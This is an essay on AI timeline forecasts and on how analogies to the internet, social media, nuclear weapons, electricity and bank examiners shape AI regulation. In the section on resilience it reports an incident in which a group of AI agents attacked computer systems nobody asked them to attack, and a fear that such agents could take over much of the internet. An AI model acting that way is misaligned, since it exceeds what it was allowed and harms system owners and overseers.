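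The AI Futures Project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) on November 10. All of its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50 percent. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. A year earlier, the three who signed the joint statement had given medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, a similar milestone.

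Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he had changed his mind. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

These revisions support each other less than they seem to. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, and AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for Patel's revision. In both cases, AI's gains are strongest where a computer can check the answer. Jaffe and Sherburn show how much a forecast can depend on extending such a trend. When they put TasteVal's three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved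 from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that their easily checked tasks are representative of research at the leading companies.

Others still expect a longer wait. In late November, AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

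Most of these dates are about what AI will be able to do, and its effects on society could come much later. Suppose AI can replace the best researchers by the end of 2027 and finds a promising drug that same week. With a year of laboratory and animal tests and the usual eight years for trials and approval, patients would get the drug at the end of 2036. New software, by contrast, could reach customers within days.

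## How the choice of analogy shapes policy

Governments are deciding how to regulate AI before anyone knows how quickly it will change the economy. Many politicians and company leaders base their arguments on an earlier technology that they think governments handled well or badly. People who compare AI with the early internet usually want few rules, while those who compare it with nuclear weapons want licences and inspectors. Each argument depends on a premise about the earlier technology that may not hold for AI.

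### The internet and light regulation

In July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its main principles were that private companies should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions. President Clinton directed federal agencies to follow them (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). The Framework argued that the technology changed so fast that new rules were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". It also predicted that competition and consumer choice would keep companies in check. It still called for governments to prevent fraud and protect copyright, and it expressed doubt that companies alone could keep electronic payments safe.

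Congress followed in 1998 with the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states from introducing new taxes on internet access for three years.

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wants to treat AI the way President Clinton treated the internet. He and former senator Phil Gramm opened a 2024 op-ed on AI by praising Clinton's approach, according to Lawfare. In May 2025 Cruz led the committee's *Winning the AI Race* hearing, where he hinted at a bill that would echo the internet policy of the mid-1990s, IAPP's *A view from DC* reports. Sam Altman of OpenAI opposed mandatory testing before release and suggested the lightly regulated early internet as a model, according to Tampa Free Press' *US Warned*.

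Two weeks later the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Digital Liberty's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* compares such a moratorium with the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. The Center for American Progress (2025) objects that the 1998 act covered one well-defined activity, taxation, while the AI moratorium covered far more. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

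Cruz's main evidence for light regulation is economic growth. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *‘We Must Do Both’*, he points out that the American and EU economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. He attributes the difference to the technology industry and shale oil and gas. But shale has nothing to do with internet policy, and population growth explains much of the gap. The US population has grown by about 31 percent since 1993, compared with about 6 percent in today's EU countries. If output per person had grown equally fast in both, the American economy would still be about 23 percent larger.

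The argument for light regulation depends on the assumptions that customers can leave a bad product and that governments can repair any harm later. Both are weaker for AI. The historian Kate Flach observes in TIME's *What 1990s Internet History Tells Us About the AI Boom* (2025) that companies sold the internet to households in the 1990s, while AI companies increasingly sell to employers. A worker whose boss requires an AI tool can't switch to a competitor's. Some harms from AI, such as a large cyberattack, could be much harder to repair than those from an early online shop.

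The internet's history also supports policies that Cruz didn't propose. Axios (2025) reports that at the May 2025 hearing, Senator Tammy Duckworth defended public research funding by asking whether recent budget cutters would have cancelled the project that created the internet. The Framework acknowledged that government had helped pay for the internet's early development.

### Social media and acting early

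At the Senate Judiciary Committee's first hearing on ChatGPT-era AI in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and had to do better on AI. Sanders and Schneier make the same argument about the companies' incentives.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that governments can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it and it is hard to change. People who compare AI to social media think governments waited too long to regulate social media, and want them to accept the risk of writing rules for AI with incomplete knowledge.

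California did this in 2025 with SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also send a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. When he signed the law, Governor Gavin Newsom warned that, without proper safeguards, both chatbots and social media could exploit children.

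The premise that early rules will address the harms that turn out to matter could fail for AI because the products are changing quickly. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 had this problem. It limited the data that websites could collect from children under 13, and social networks later adopted 13 as their minimum age. Many children lied about their age, and the law did nothing about algorithmic feeds, which didn't yet exist. A rule for today's chatbots could become outdated in the same way, as Clinton's Framework would have predicted. It may still be worth having if it is narrow and cheap to follow, as requirements for reminders and a procedure for suicidal users are.

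Cruz draws on both precedents. He wants light rules for AI, but he also proposes to ban social media accounts for children under 13 and algorithmic recommendations for those under 17. These positions could be consistent if he thinks children need more protection than adults, but he would then have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to children who use AI companions.

### Nuclear technology, licences and inspectors

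In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented the United Nations with a plan for controlling nuclear energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. It would license the safer activities and send inspectors to look for secret ones. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, so the plan failed.

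The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a more modest role and doesn't own nuclear facilities. Its inspectors check countries' records of their nuclear material against measurements, seals and cameras to see whether any is missing. They pay particular attention to amounts large enough to make a bomb, about 8 kilograms of plutonium by the agency's estimate.

In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two other OpenAI leaders wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced AI. They proposed an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for projects above a threshold of capability or computing power.

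Inspection works for nuclear weapons because bomb material is scarce and detectable, but anyone can copy an AI model cheaply once its weights are public, as Makrehchi pointed out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. An inspector who counts every copy in a data centre can't know how many will exist the next day.

The chips that train the largest models are somewhat like uranium, since only a few factories can make them and a large data centre is hard to hide. But an inspector who finds chips still has to learn what they have been computing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and developers would keep records of how they had trained it. Inspectors would take a sample of chips and rerun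 short parts of the training to check that the records matched the snapshots. The method would need governments to track where advanced chips go, and it becomes less effective as training requires fewer chips. It also can't restrict models whose weights are already public.

The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning even for people who accept the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. The United States couldn't get an agreement in 1946, even though it was the only nuclear power. Several companies in at least two rival countries now build advanced AI. Opponents of licensing also worry about who would benefit from it. One critic, quoted in Making Science Public (2024), argues that rules inspired by nuclear weapons won't stop anyone from building powerful AI but "will protect tech companies from competition".

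### Electricity, standards and skills

Early electric wiring started fires, and insurers had to pay for the damage. In 1881 New York's fire insurers published safety rules for electrical installations. Insurers and engineers agreed on a National Electrical Code in 1897. Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation founded with insurers' support, listed the fittings that passed its tests. Owners who followed the rules could get cheaper insurance. Many cities and states later turned the code into law.

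Governments also helped people adopt electricity. In the mid-1930s only about one in ten American farms had it, because private companies saw little profit in running lines to scattered customers. Under the Rural Electrification Act of 1936, the federal government offered cheap loans to farmers' cooperatives to build power lines and to farmers to pay for wiring and appliances. By the mid-1950s more than nine in ten farms had electricity.

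The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) makes a similar diagnosis without using electricity as a precedent. It attributes slow adoption in fields such as health care partly to distrust and a lack of clear standards, and recommends new standards, places to test AI under relaxed rules, and training for workers. Ding's history of industrial powers supports the emphasis on training, since he credits America's rise partly to its many trained engineers.

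The insurers' approach depends on accidents being frequent and mostly local. Insurers could count fires, find the causes and improve the electrical code. A faulty socket could burn down one building, but a flaw in an AI model is present in every copy, so millions of users could face it on the same day. Insurers would also learn little about a kind of disaster that had never happened. AI models are also harder to test, because companies update them every few months, while a socket stays the same after it passes. The electrical approach therefore suits everyday failures, such as a medical tool that misses cases of sepsis, better than rare catastrophes.

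### Fifty-five ways to describe AI

These four comparisons are a small sample. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists 55 descriptions of AI, and the policies each tends to favour, in *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023). He sorts them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, how they use it, or what it does to society. Regulators who see AI as a product, for example, will use product safety law, which can miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model. Regulators who see it as a field of science will want researchers to publish freely.

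Some of Maas's examples come from earlier technology policy. The American military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space, and this framing supported the creation of US Cyber Command. Comparing data to oil suggests that it belongs to whoever extracts it, whereas comparing it to labour suggests that companies owe something to the people who produce it.

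The choice of analogy can also decide a lawsuit. Artists who sued the makers of image generators described the generators as collage tools that store compressed copies of the artists' work, which would make copyright infringement likely. Some defenders compared the software to an art inspector who measures every picture and keeps none of them. A court that treats a chatbot as a search engine might protect the company behind it under Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for material written by others. If the court instead treats the chatbot as the author, it would hold the company responsible for false statements.

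Maas doesn't think one analogy is correct for every purpose. He warns that an unsuitable analogy can become entrenched in law, after which people stop noticing that it is an analogy. His cases show that policies often match the metaphors used at the time, but they can't show how much the metaphors mattered, because people may choose a metaphor to support a policy they already want. For example, generals who wanted a cyber command would have had good reason to call the internet a domain of war.

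### Bank examiners at an AI company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, citing the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started working under these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company compared its six METR evaluators with resident bank examiners. The evaluators have desks, company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to redact certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

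The comparison supports the idea that people inside a company can find problems outsiders would miss, but it doesn't hold for authority. An American bank can't refuse its examiners, and regulators can order it to change its practices or remove its executives. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies.

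METR seems to have an advantage over American bank examiners because it publishes its conclusions, while their reports are confidential. However, examiners can enforce their findings without publicity, but METR can't, so it has to persuade readers. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the speed of AI research. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but readers then have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

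Legal authority doesn't guarantee good supervision either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its examiners. According to Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, the US Government Accountability Office repeated its concern in June 2026 that the FDIC, a bank regulator, doesn't require its case managers to rotate between banks. Rotation is meant to prevent capture, in which supervisors start to see things as the company does. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess face the same risk, so AI companies that adopt resident examiners should also rotate them.

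Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. A law that guaranteed access would make METR much more like a bank examiner. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be designing its own regulation at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down.

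### Do comparisons change people's minds?

Thomas Gilovich tested the effect of irrelevant historical cues in *Seeing the Past in the Present* (1981). Political science students read about an imaginary small democracy threatened by an aggressive neighbour and recommended what the United States should do. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials met in Winston Churchill Hall, details meant to recall the Second World War. In the other, refugees fled in small boats and officials met in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who read the first version favoured stronger intervention. Yet both groups gave about the same ratings of how closely the crisis resembled each war, so the students seem not to have noticed the influence.

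Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky found a similar effect with a metaphor in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). People read about an invented city where rising crime was described as either a virus or a beast. Just over half of those who read the virus version recommended tougher law enforcement, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who read the beast version. Hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor when explaining their answer.

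This result has not held up well. Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four follow-up experiments for *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a version without either metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked people for their views before the reading. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, but the metaphors made no detectable difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the metaphor effect again in 2015 after revising how they classified the policies, so it may exist but depend on the details of the test.

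Experiments on AI have mostly varied what it is called rather than which past technology it is compared to. Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) described the same decision-making software to different people as an algorithm, a computer program or artificial intelligence, among other terms. The name affected how complex people thought the software was and how much they trusted it. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from more than 12,000 responses by Americans over a year. The metaphors helped predict whether people trusted AI and wanted to use it. But people chose their own metaphors, and someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief.

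All these experiments measure a quick reaction to a short text. Officials spend months on a policy and hear rival comparisons from opponents, which could weaken the effect of any single one. But they may also hear a favourite comparison hundreds of times, which could strengthen its effect.

### How Korea shaped the war in Vietnam

In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong used declassified documents and interviews to study the Vietnam decision that President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers faced in 1965. They had to choose between leaving, continuing as before, and several levels of bombing and ground combat. They often discussed three precedents. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia. In Korea in 1950, American troops had saved the South, but China had entered the war when those troops advanced towards its border. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954,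 the Vietnamese had defeated the French.

Khong argues that the Korean War analogy mattered most. Munich could explain why Johnson chose to fight, but it gave little guidance on how. Korea suggested that intervention would work if the United States avoided provoking China, so Johnson chose gradual bombing and ground troops and rejected the heavier attacks on North Vietnam that some generals wanted. George Ball, a senior diplomat, could not persuade his colleagues that Vietnam was different. He pointed out that South Korea had had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, whereas South Vietnam had neither a stable government nor a clear front line.

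Officials might have decided to fight in Vietnam first and chosen the precedent afterwards. Khong replies that they used the analogies in private as well as in speeches, and that the Korean War analogy helps explain which military option they picked. This is good evidence that analogies can narrow the choice between options, but weaker evidence that the Korean War analogy led Johnson to fight, since an adviser who already wanted to fight would naturally prefer Korea to Dien Bien Phu as a precedent.

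Policy positions may shape the choice of analogy, rather than the reverse. In *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process* (1995), Andrew Taylor and John Rourke examined the debate in Congress over whether to authorise war against Iraq in 1991. Supporters tended to cite Munich and opponents Vietnam, but Taylor and Rourke concluded that members mainly used the comparisons to justify positions that followed from their party and ideology.

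Debates about AI show signs of the same habit. In May 2023, Altman told senators that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems, and that month he also proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI. Two years later, with a new administration hostile to regulation, he recommended the early internet as a model. Karpf reports that by September 2026 Altman had responded favourably to Amodei's plan to slow AI down. Altman may have changed his mind as AI and the evidence changed. But the histories of nuclear technology and the early internet were the same in 2023 and 2025, so they can't explain why he switched analogies.

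### Resilience and the cost of waiting

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor look for policies that don't depend on predicting AI's future. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to withstand harms and recover from them. This means acting before disaster strikes, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks, hiring technical experts and protecting researchers who look for flaws. They oppose drastic measures such as restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, such restrictions would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few systems that could all fail.

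Critics reply that a society can't recover from some harms, and that governments may learn too late which ones these are. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei writes that AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of "a country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. He says that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on modest steps such as transparency laws and data on jobs because nothing stronger seemed possible, and that these steps are not enough. In an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but by September Amodei feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

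A made-up example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a strict licensing law costs society 10 units, and there is a 10 percent chance that AI is dangerous enough to need it. If AI is that dangerous and the law comes too late, the damage is 200. Passing the law now costs 10. If q is the chance that a clear warning would come too late, the expected cost of waiting is

0.1 × [(1 − q) × 10 + q × 200] = 1 + 19q.

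Waiting is better if q is below about 47 percent. If the chance that AI is so dangerous rises to 20 percent, waiting is better only if q is below about 21 percent. Someone who expects decades of gradual change will choose a low q, because they expect many small accidents before a large one, while someone who expects AI to speed up its own development will choose a high q.

The example assumes that the law would prevent the damage and do no other harm, which Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute. If licensing left a few companies with dangerous power, the harm from acting early could be irreversible too.

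### Measures that suit several comparisons

Some policies make sense whichever comparison is right. The table gives rough judgments about which measures someone who takes each comparison seriously should support.

| Measure | Internet | Social media | Nuclear technology | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies report serious AI accidents | Yes, if simple | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside experts test models and publish results | Yes, if voluntary | Yes | Yes, if secrets stay protected | Yes |
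| Governments hire technical staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Companies need a licence to train the largest models | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Developers publish model weights | Yes | Unclear | No | Probably |
| Congress blocks state AI laws without replacing them | Yes | No | No | No |

The first three measures are easy to reverse and mainly produce information, which would help officials learn which comparison fits. The joint statement that Narayanan and Kapoor signed with three *AI 2027* authors in November 2025 supports this part of the table. Both sides endorsed transparency, auditing and reporting, and agreed that governments need to be able to follow what AI companies are doing. They also agreed that AI's spread through the economy is generally good.

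People who see AI as a normal technology and people who expect superintelligence would have difficulty agreeing on whether to publish model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open releases promote competition and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

Governments can postpone some of these harder choices by agreeing on a trigger for action. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky proposed that developers commit to specific safeguards if their models reach specific abilities. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer would have to keep it from the public until strong protections were in place. People who doubt that AI will ever reach the trigger would give up little by accepting the rule. But a model might pass the threshold between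 two tests, or inside a company that outsiders can't inspect, so the safeguards could come too late.

An expiry date is another way to hedge, since it forces legislators to look at the evidence again. The Internet Tax Freedom Act had one, but Congress kept extending the law and made it permanent in 2016.
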